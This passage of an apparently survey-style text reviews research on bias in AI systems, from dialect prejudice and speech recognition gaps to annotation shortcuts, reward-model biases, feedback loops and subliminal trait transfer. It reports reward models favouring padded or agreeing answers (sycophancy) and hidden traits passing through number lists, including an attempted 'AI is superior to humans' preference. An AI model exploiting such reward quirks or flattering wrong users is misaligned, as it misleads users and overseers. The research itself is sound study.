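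For the recommendations, the bias score is the share of stereotypical choices minus the share of counter-stereotypical ones, so 0 means no bias and 1 means every choice fits the stereotype. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the passages when choosing between jobs that need a lot of education, such as psychiatry, and jobs that need little, such as farm work. It gave the dialect writer the job that needs less education about 95% of the time. Of the 120 combinations of model, stereotype and kind of prompt, 117 showed a significant bias.

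To test whether the models were treating dialect as bad spelling, Bui and colleagues compared the dialect passages with standard German filled with random errors. All the models showed more bias against the dialect for every stereotype except friendliness, and the difference was significant in every model for carelessness and rural life. Errors alone can't explain the result, although they also produced some bias.

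Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. They were more biased in all 22 significant comparisons involving job and housing decisions based on passages. Bui and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more about society, including its prejudices.

In most of the significant German comparisons, naming the dialect produced more bias than showing text written in it, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found little bias in their American study when they named the racial group. The results may differ because developers train models to be careful about race but have paid much less attention to dialect.

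The scores overstate how often a slight preference would affect a real decision, as do forced choices between two CVs. The passages are also unusual because most Germans speak their dialect more than they write it.

### Hate-speech labels and speech recognition

Prejudice against dialects can also come from the people who label data. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that in several widely used collections of tweets, those with features of African American English were more likely to be labeled toxic. Classifiers trained on these collections flagged such tweets as offensive up to twice as often as others. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if the instructions drew their attention to its dialect, which suggests that many had misread ordinary phrases as insults.

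Adding harmless examples made Jigsaw's toxicity model somewhat less likely to flag text for containing identity words. This is harder to do for African American English because a dialect affects grammar, spelling and vocabulary throughout a text. Blocklists also leave fewer ordinary examples of the dialect to learn from.

Speech recognition has its own measure of unequal service. The word error rate compares a system's transcript with a correct one:

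$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. If a system turns "he was finna leave the house now" into "he was final leave house now", it has substituted "final" for "finna" and deleted "the". That is two errors in seven words, an error rate of 29%.

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and White Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. More than 20% of the recordings of Black speakers had at least half as many errors as words, compared with under 2% of the recordings of White speakers. The researchers traced most of the gap to the part of each system that handles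 sounds, rather than the part that predicts likely words, so a dictionary of dialect words would not have closed it.

Those figures describe systems from 2020. Recognizers now cover far more languages, and Caciolai and colleagues mention one from Meta that handles more than 1,600. But a system that covers a language may not be equally accurate for everyone who speaks it, so developers have to measure error rates separately for each accent and dialect.

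### Soap in Nepal

Image collections can also overrepresent some countries. James Zou and Londa Schiebinger pointed out in *Nature* in 2018 that more than 45% of the photos in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image recognition models, came from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. China and India, with 36% of the world's people, together supplied 3%.

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), Terrance de Vries and colleagues tested commercial image recognizers on photos of household objects from homes around the world. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with monthly incomes under $50 than for those with incomes over $3,500. It was 15 to 20 points lower for homes in Somalia and Burkina Faso than for homes in the United States.

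The mistakes involve both the objects and their surroundings. The recognizers mistook bars of soap for food in a photo from Nepal, but recognized soap in a British photo, where it was in a dispenser beside a tap. Networks can learn to use taps and dispensers as a shortcut for identifying soap, just as they can use grass to identify cows.

The way people collect photos can cancel the benefit of adding more from poorer countries. A search for the English word "wedding" returns different pictures from a search for the Hindi word. Filtering can also skew the data set, since CLIP filters pass images from non-Western websites less often.

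### Giving a model the World Values Survey

A model's values are harder to test than its ability to recognize objects such as soap. Questions about values have no correct answer, so researchers compare the model's answers with those that people give in large surveys. The best known is the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about subjects such as religion, trust and family since the 1980s.

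Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) used it in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*. They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten questions from this survey and its European counterpart. The questions included how important God is in one's life and whether abortion is ever justifiable. Political scientists use the answers to place countries on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. If a model's answers put it at $(x_m, y_m)$ and a country's average is $(x_c, y_c)$, the cultural distance between them is

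$$d = \sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}$$

All five models gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. When the three newest models were told to answer like a person from a particular country, their answers moved closer to that country's real answers for 71% to 81% of countries. For the rest, naming the country didn't help or made the match worse.

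In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues found in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* that naming a country in the prompt moved a model's answers towards those of its people, but the answers sometimes reflected harmful stereotypes about them.

Changing the language of the prompt has less consistent effects. In the same study, translating the questions did not necessarily bring the answers closer to those of people who speak the language. In the 2024 paper *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models' answers with survey answers from Egypt and the United States, and found a closer match when the prompt was in the country's main language. Both results are plausible, because Arabic text carries information about Arab societies, but a model can also answer in Arabic with views it learned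 mostly from English text.

### Do these surveys measure anything?

Surveys rely on respondents having opinions and giving roughly the same answers from one day to the next. Language models may not meet these conditions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Ariba Khan and colleagues, 2025) found that models' apparent cultural values changed with the format of the question, and that a model's position on some cultural dimensions did not predict its position on others.

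Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised a more basic problem in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. Many models favour whichever option comes first or has a certain letter. When the researchers randomized the order to cancel this out, the models' answers were close to uniformly random. A model that guesses will still resemble any group whose members happen to divide almost evenly between the options, and researchers using the method would conclude that the model shares that group's values.

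Suppose people in two countries rate something from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and the average is 2 in one country and 6 in the other. Random answers average 5.5, so a model that answers at random appears culturally close to the second country.

The usual reply is that researchers can average over many wordings and that better models give steadier answers. Jared Moore and colleagues found in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) that large models answered fairly consistently across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial subjects. Tao and colleagues also varied the wording of their prompts. Guessing can't explain why naming a country usually moves the answers towards that country.

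These replies show that the answers of larger models contain some real information. But a researcher still has to look at the advice a model gives about a marriage or a difficult parent to learn whether its answers on a ten-point scale predict that advice.

### Stereotypes in stories in ten languages

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models generate stories instead of answering survey questions. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as a religion or a level of education, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. Combining 79 attributes with 36 situations gave 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated the material by hand into ten languages, and the models generated about 650,000 stories in all. Three language models then extracted other details about the character from each story.

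The researchers looked for attributes that appeared together unusually often. If $a$ is the attribute in the prompt and $b$ one that the model added, the lift is

$$\text{Lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

For example, if 30% of a model's Jewish characters worked in finance but only 10% of its characters overall did, the lift would be 3. Le Jeune and colleagues kept the 1,580 statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2. Most were harmless, such as the one between being a child and being a student. A panel of 247 people in Britain rated about 15% of the associations as reinforcing a harmful stereotype.

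Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All of them linked non-binary characters with creative jobs, and 12 linked business, finance and law with being Jewish. Models that users rate more highly did not produce fewer harmful associations.

The stereotypes changed considerably with the language of the prompt. For a given model, about half of the harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. Stories that linked rural life with illiteracy came almost entirely from languages spoken in developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch had many harmful associations in common. Dutch belongs to a different language family from the other two, so shared social conditions seem a better explanation than grammar. A few associations appeared in all ten languages, including one between women and office support work.

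The language also changed where the characters came from. In Hindi, 84% of those with a known origin came from South Asia, and in Portuguese, 80% came from Latin America. In English, slightly more came from Latin America (37%) than from North America (33%).

Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that models adopt the prejudices of the society a language evokes and direct more harm at that society's minorities. The evidence is strong for the first claim but mixed for the second. They listed the vulnerable groups for each language in advance and tested whether harmful associations about them were more common in that language than in others. Of the 26 tests with enough data, 7 showed a significant increase, 4 showed a decrease and 15 showed no significant difference. English prompts produced more harmful associations about Latin Americans, and French prompts produced more about Jews and sub-Saharan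 Africans. None of the eight tests about Muslims showed an increase.

Three of the four decreases concerned Christians in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, because harmful associations about Christians were more common in the languages of mostly Christian countries. These associations had little to do with religion. In English, 78% of the Christian characters had low incomes and almost half were immigrants. The models had attached stereotypes about poor migrants to the word "Christian", which shows how hard it is to separate one attribute from another.

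The amount of text in a language did not predict how many distinct harmful stereotypes that language produced. Italian had 171, Arabic 157 and English 150, even though English has far more web pages than either. Ten languages are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The counts for languages such as Hindi and Arabic may also be too low, because the British panel could easily have overlooked stereotypes that readers in Delhi or Cairo would recognize.

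## Heuristic bias: rules of thumb learned from data

Models can also learn rules of thumb that are unrelated to any group of people. Some rely on coincidences in the data set and let a model produce answers without learning the intended task, as when OLMo 2 associated sentence patterns with subject areas. Others are human habits of judgement that a model learns from text or from people's ratings.

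### Getting the answer from half of the question

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true given the first (entailment), might be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). To build SNLI, a widely used data set for this task, researchers gave crowd workers photo captions and asked for one new sentence of each kind. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

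Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier using only the second sentence of each pair. It correctly labelled 67% of the SNLI test pairs and about 53% of those in MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied text. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

The classifier could do this because the workers' habits left patterns known as annotation artefacts. To write a true sentence quickly, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors", much as the instructions had. For a neutral sentence they often added a purpose or a reason. For a contradiction they used "no" or "nobody", or mentioned a cat, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

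More capable models relied on the same patterns. One of the strongest at the time scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that the one-sentence classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Pairs with obvious giveaways may also be easier to understand, so shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. The problem is that certain kinds of sentence appear too often with certain labels, although, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, this doesn't make any single example wrong.

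Other data sets have similar problems. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work in which models given only the second sentence beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten data sets. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't help much. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found giveaways in the sentences that language models wrote. Classifiers that had learned one model's giveaways worked much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the language models may produce similar giveaways.

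### When shared words mislead

A model can also use both sentences without working out what they mean. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. To test this, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 template-based sentence pairs. The word-overlap rule, or a narrower version of it, is right for half of the pairs and wrong for the rest.

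They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four were almost always right when the rule gave the correct answer, but when it gave the wrong one they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got every pair wrong in which the only change was that two people swapped roles, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". In the later experiment with 100 copies of BERT, some copies did much better on such pairs.

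Training on MultiNLI favors the rule, because it gives the right label for 2,158 of the training pairs it applies to and the wrong label for 261, an accuracy of 89%. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the first sentence but not in the second. A model can label those correctly with another shortcut, without learning any grammar.

The table shows accuracy on the misleading pairs only. The figures for BERT come from *UNMASK* (2026), and those for the two larger models, both from 2023, come from Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*

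| What the sentences share | Example of a misleading pair | BERT | Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 10% | 42% | 100% |
| An unbroken string of words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1% | 6% | 74% |
| A complete clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 5% | 1% | 80% |

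The larger Llama 2 70B scored 41% on the pairs in the first row. When Yuan and colleagues added three solved examples from MultiNLI to the prompt, it answered "entailment" almost every time and its score fell to 4%. Some small models still do poorly. Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% on HANS as a whole, close to chance, according to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

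### Current models can do the task but still use the clues

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on sentence pairs that none of them could have memorized. They took the first sentence of each pair from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write the second. Volunteers then checked the labels. The pairs included 168 that imitated MultiNLI's style and 148 that avoided the best-known cues to its labels.

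The models scored 98% to 100% on the pairs in MultiNLI's style and 93% to 98% on the pairs without giveaways, so they don't need the giveaways. To find out whether they use them anyway, the researchers deleted every noun, which would turn "Two dogs are running through a field" into "Two are running through a". They then calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}$$

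Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, 33.3%. A model whose accuracy drops from 98% to 70% keeps 57% of its advantage over guessing.

Without nouns, the models kept 50% to 75% of their advantage on the pairs in MultiNLI's style and 37% to 57% on the others. Keeping only the nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", reversed the result. The models then kept 42% to 59% of their advantage on the pairs in MultiNLI's style and 62% to 74% on the others.

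A careful reader would find "not" useful too, so the reversal alone doesn't prove that the models take shortcuts. Better evidence comes from the pairs in MultiNLI's style that a classifier could solve from the second sentence alone. When nouns were deleted, the models' accuracy fell 11 to 28 points less on these pairs than on the others in that style. The samples are small, and most pairs were checked by only one volunteer, but all eight models showed the same pattern.

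### Anchoring and framing

Psychologists have documented many habits of judgement that cause errors. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, give an example prompt that asks which allocation level a manager would choose for some purpose. The anchored version first asks, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" A model shows anchoring if it chooses a higher allocation with this question than without it.

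Framing changes a decision by presenting the same facts in different words. For example, a model might answer yes to "Would you recommend a treatment with a 90% survival rate?" but no when the prompt gives a 10% mortality rate instead.

Researchers measure such biases by giving a model a neutral prompt and a manipulated one, both with answers on a numbered scale. If the scale has $n$ options and the model's average choice is $\mu_C$ for the neutral prompt and $\mu_T$ for the manipulated one, the score is

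$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

where $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model moved in the direction people usually do. If a high anchor raises the average choice from 5 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.16.

### Pre-training or fine-tuning?

Models could pick up these habits from the general text used in pre-training or from the instructions and answers used in fine-tuning. To separate the two, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two instruction collections, Tulu 2 and Flan. They ran each combination three times, with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. They treated each model's 32 scores as coordinates, so models with similar biases are close together.

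Models with different pre-training were on average 12% farther apart than models with the same pre-training. The corresponding difference for instruction data was only 4%. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

Pre-training therefore seems to matter more, but fine-tuning can bring out a tendency that was barely visible before. On one test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, both pre-trained models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most of the new models were biased in the same direction as the model they were built on.

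The experiment may understate the effect of fine-tuning. To save computing power, the researchers trained only a limited set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the text they were trained on may not be the only reason they differ. The experiment covered instruction data but not preference training.

### Are models more biased than people?

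Whether language models are more or less prone to a bias than people depends on the bias. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone, such as thinking a keen hiker is more likely to be a truck driver and a birdwatcher than to be a truck driver. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites a study in which GPT-5 made this mistake in 18.8% of judgements and people made it in 58.5%. *CogBias* (2026) cites findings that models are about as susceptible to framing as people are, and sometimes more so after instruction training.

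Some biases in language models run in the opposite direction from people's. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave 30 decision scenarios to seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven showed anchoring, with an average score of 0.16. But the average score for framing was −0.34, which means wording tended to shift the models' choices in the opposite direction from people's. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan) were also reversed in every model. But the study used only five scenarios per bias, so these three reversals could be due to the choice of scenarios.

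Reasoning before answering did not reduce the biases. On average, reasoning models' scores were 0.03 farther from zero than those of comparable models that didn't reason, a difference small enough to be chance. But GPT-5.1 used only about 118 reasoning tokens per answer and Claude at most 620 on average, so much longer reasoning might still help. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring in simulated price negotiations.

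### How preference training creates rules of thumb

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A standard way to turn the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers into a predicted choice is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

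Suppose people prefer the longer answer 60% of the time because longer answers tend to be more complete. A reward model that learned only this pattern would score the longer answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. The language model could then gain 0.41 in reward by padding its answers without making them more complete. Length was a fair sign of quality in the answers people compared, but it no longer is once a model is trained to exploit it.

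If people favour answers that match their own opinions, the reward model can also learn to score agreement highly, and the language model then learns to agree. Researchers call this sycophancy.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules in four recent reward models and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they had each reward model choose between correct and incorrect answers to maths problems, then lengthened the correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477. The older model did no better than chance at the original lengths but usually chose the correct answer once it was longer. Several newer models were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

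All five models preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure". Adding this phrase to correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The position of the correct option in a list also affected the results, with deviations of 2% to 28%.

The researchers tested for agreement using only questions that the reward model answered correctly on its own. They then added a user's suggestion to the prompt and recorded how often the reward model sided with the user.

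| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The ideal figures would be 0% and 100%. DeBERTa sided with users about equally often whether they were right or wrong.

### Which biases yield to correction

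Fein and colleagues tried to remove the biases without retraining. Just before a reward model gives its score, it turns the answer into an embedding, $h$. Subtracting the average $h$ of short answers from the average $h$ of long ones gives a direction that represents length. If $p$ is that direction, scaled to a length of 1, the correction is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

which removes the part of $h$ that lies along $p$.

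This worked fairly well for simple features. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The penalty for expressing uncertainty shrank in all five models, and position bias shrank in three. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models was 70.1% before the corrections and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards. However, the practical gain was small. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each maths question, removing the length direction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

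The method failed for agreement, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right or had other drawbacks. Fein and colleagues also classify reward models' preferences for the writing styles of particular language models as hard to correct this way. They did not train language models with the five reward models, so their figures measure what the reward models score highly but not how much of it a finished assistant would learn.

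### When models grade other models

Developers also use ordinary language models as graders, often to choose the better of two answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had models judge pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 chose the same answer both times in 65% of cases and whichever answer came first in another 30%. Claude v1 was consistent in only 24%. The researchers also padded some answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-4 preferred the padded version 9% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred it 91% of the time.

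Length can distort rankings even without added repetition. Yann Dubois and colleagues reported in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) that one model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether its instructions asked for short or detailed answers. These graders are now old, but recent reward models also have position and length biases, which suggests that the problem persists. Labels can matter as well as order. Oh and Demberg found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

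### Is a rule of thumb always a fault?

Many of these rules are right most of the time. The word-overlap rule has an accuracy of 89% on the MultiNLI pairs it applies to, and longer answers often contain more. An anchor can also be informative. If a colleague asks whether you intend to spend more than 74% of a budget, there is probably a reason for that number. Jhang therefore presents the same anchors both as the output of a random-number generator and as figures from a reliable source. A good judge should ignore the random number but may reasonably move towards the figure from the reliable source. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, also reject the assumption that less bias means better decisions.

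Whether a rule helps depends on how accurate the model is without it. Suppose users who suggest an answer are right 80% of the time. A model that is right 60% of the time on its own would do better by always following them, but a model that is right 95% of the time would do worse. Fein and colleagues tested agreement with the user only on questions the reward model could already answer correctly, where following the user could only do harm. On the questions they left out, following the user would sometimes have helped. A reward model can therefore reasonably give weight to a user's opinion, but it shouldn't let that opinion override an answer it can identify as correct.

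A rule's mistakes also cluster in certain cases, as with the background rule for bird photos. A word-overlap rule fails whenever two people swap roles, and a rule of agreeing with the user fails whenever the user is wrong, which is when a correction would be most useful. A sensible aim is to stop the rule from deciding those cases without making the model ignore the feature. Fein and colleagues take this approach to length, accepting that longer answers may earn higher rewards overall but objecting if extra words alone lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one.

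## How bias grows and spreads beyond the first model

A rule of thumb can make a model's output more skewed than the data it learned from. This is bias amplification. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured it for programs that name both the activity in a photo and the person doing it. If $c(o,g)$ is the number of photos that pair activity $o$ with gender $g$, that gender's share of the activity is

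$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

The amplification is the majority gender's share in the model's predictions minus its share in the training data:

$$A = b_{\text{model}} - b_{\text{data}}$$

In the training photos, 66% of the people cooking were women. In the model's predictions for new photos, 84% were women, so the model amplified the bias by 18 percentage points.

Cooking was an unusually bad case. Amplification averaged 5.0 points across 212 activities, and fewer than half of them showed any. It tended to be larger where the data were already lopsided, averaging 7.2 points for activities in which one gender had a share above 70%.

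### Why accuracy rewards exaggeration

Suppose 60% of the training photos of an activity show women, and a new photo gives a model no clue whether the person is a man or a woman. The model will be right in 60% of such cases if it always predicts "woman", but in only 52% ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$) if it matches the data's balance by predicting "woman" at random 60% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore favours always predicting "woman", which exaggerates the imbalance in the data.

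Most photos contain some evidence of the person's gender. If 60% of the photos show women, and the model identifies gender correctly in 70% of all photos and labels the rest "woman", women's share of its answers is $0.7 \times 60\% + 30\% = 72\%$. The amplification grows with the share of photos on which the model has to guess.

An experiment by Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, supports this explanation. They trained a network to decide whether sets of 12 faces looked sad or happy on average, and changed only the labels. Exactly half of the sets were sad, so the table gives the number of percentage points by which the share of "sad" answers exceeded 50%.

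| Labels used in training | Excess of "sad" in the labels | Excess of "sad" in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct, except for 3% switched | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's judgements | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random, with slightly more "sad" | 3 points | 50 points |

With random labels, the faces didn't help predict the label, so the network answered "sad" every time. People's judgements matched the correct answers only 63% of the time, and the network's skew was in between. Cleaner labels can therefore reduce amplification even if they are just as skewed.

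### Amplification that shrinks under a fairer comparison

Some measured bias amplification comes from comparing a model's output with the wrong part of its training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) tested Stable Diffusion on prompts for 62 occupations, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". Women made up 10% of the engineers it drew, compared with 25% of those in training images whose captions mentioned an engineer.

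But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the images of female mechanics had captions that specified gender, compared with 30% of the images of male mechanics. The prompts never specified gender, and among training images of engineers whose captions didn't either, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images.

For each occupation, Seshadri and colleagues measured how much farther the generated images were from an even split than the training images were, then averaged the results.

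| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that don't specify gender | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure slightly understates the amplification, because many captions state the person's gender and the model's images nearly always match it. For captions that don't state gender, the amplification was 2.05 points. Most of the apparent amplification still came from a mismatch in wording, which fits the finding by Girrbach and colleagues that co-occurrence in captions predicts much of the gender skew in Stable Diffusion's pictures.

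This affects the remedy, though it doesn't help a user who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten. A developer who blames the model for a skew already in the plainly worded captions will try to fix the wrong thing.

OLMo's base language model was more skewed towards men than its training data, and Thaler and colleagues found that changing how it chose its words had little effect. One setting sampled words according to their probabilities, so always choosing the likelier answer can't explain the amplification in that setting. However, they compared counts of gendered words in training sentences with counts in whole generated passages, and left out passages that mentioned both genders, so part of the difference may again come from the comparison.

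### When a model's output becomes training data

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text, images or labels that other models produced. Some of it gets into training sets by accident, because people post it online. Google's researchers began to watermark their translation system's output because they worried about the system learning from its own translations.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies this as a loop. The first model learns from examples labelled by people. In each later round, the data set gains $m$ new examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model, and a new model trains on everything collected so far.

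If photos of female health workers could show either doctors or nurses, and the data contain twice as many nurses, a model that always gives the likelier answer will label every new photo "nurse". Adding those labels to the next data set makes it more skewed. Labeling a random two thirds of the photos "nurse" and the rest "doctor" would leave the balance unchanged.

Whether the skew levels off depends on how much each model adds. Let $\delta$ be the most by which a model's skew can exceed that of its training data, and $B$ the training data's excess over the original human labels. The model's excess is then at most $B + \delta$. Since the new human examples have no excess, $B$ stops growing when it equals the average excess of the new examples:

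$$B = \frac{k}{m+k}(B + \delta) \quad\Rightarrow\quad B + \delta = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Taori and Hashimoto proved this upper limit. If $\delta$ is 2 percentage points and people label half of the new examples, the model's skew can exceed the original skew by at most 4 points. If people label a fifth of them, the limit is 10 points. If people label none, there is no limit.

In one experiment, half the images showed dogs, and the researchers tracked how often the model answered "dog". After 90 rounds, the rate had risen by only 0.8 points when the model labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled 50%. Accuracy improved as the data set grew.

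The bias kept growing when the feedback loop ran on the same collection of activity photos that Zhao and colleagues used. For activities in which about 70% of the people were women, the first model predicted "woman" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that figure rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied 50%. For activities with mostly men, the predictions shifted further toward men in the same way.

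Mixing in human data therefore works well only if each model adds little skew. With a $\delta$ of about 20 points, even an equal mixture has a theoretical limit of 40 points, which would take the share of women past 100%.

The way a model generates text also affects how much its biases grow. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly retrained GPT-2, a small language model, partly on its own text. When it sampled words roughly according to their probabilities, the average number of quotation marks in a passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable passage, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Toxic output fell by about 3 points under the second method because the first model was already less toxic than its data. Retraining a model on its own text can therefore exaggerate harmless tendencies too.

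These experiments used small models. In the two image experiments, the loop changed only the labels, because the new pictures always came from the same source. The proof also assumes that new human examples are as unbiased as the original ones.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The skew in the loop is visible in the labels, so a developer could measure it. Some traits are harder to find. For example, a classifier can use a model's writing to identify which web collection that model was trained on, although nobody intended the writing to carry that information.

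In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a more surprising case called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls and have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "owl".

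One explanation is that a network uses the same weights for numbers and for animals. Suppose both models start from the same weights and training has since moved the teacher's weights by $\Delta$. If the change is small, the teacher's output on a prompt $x$ differs from the student's by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta$. One step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss, then changes the student's weights by

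$$s = \eta \sum_x \big(\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta\big)\,\nabla f(x)$$

and the part of this step that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

$$s \cdot \Delta = \eta \sum_x \big(\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta\big)^2 \geq 0$$

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the prompts are about, though it may be too small to transfer the trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) develops a similar account with kernels, which measure how much training on one input changes the output on another. The argument fails if the student started from different weights, because the student's gradients then have no particular relation to $\Delta$.

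The teacher model's preference for owls came from an instruction, which doesn't change any weights. Feng and colleagues cite work suggesting that the instruction acts roughly like a fixed shift in the network's internal values, and that the student learns to reproduce the shift.

Transfer depends heavily on how the student trains. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. When training could change all of the student's weights, the student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When a rank-1 adapter limited each table of weights to a single pattern of change, the figure was 87%. Feng and colleagues suggest that tighter limits favour simple changes, and that a general preference for cats may be a simpler way to match the teacher than many separate adjustments to the numbers. Adding new sequences also strengthened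 the effect, but repeating a small set did not.

Several other findings limit how far the effect goes:

- The student normally has to start from the same base model as the teacher. Feng and colleagues found some transfer between different base models, but it was weak. Stronger cases in other work used ordinary text that still contained faint traces of the preference.
- According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), teachers that got their trait from an instruction passed on a simple preference in only one of four models tested. They failed to pass on a more complex idea, such as "AI is superior to humans".
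- The student may pick up something slightly different. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of teachers that preferred one colour often became more likely to name similar colours.

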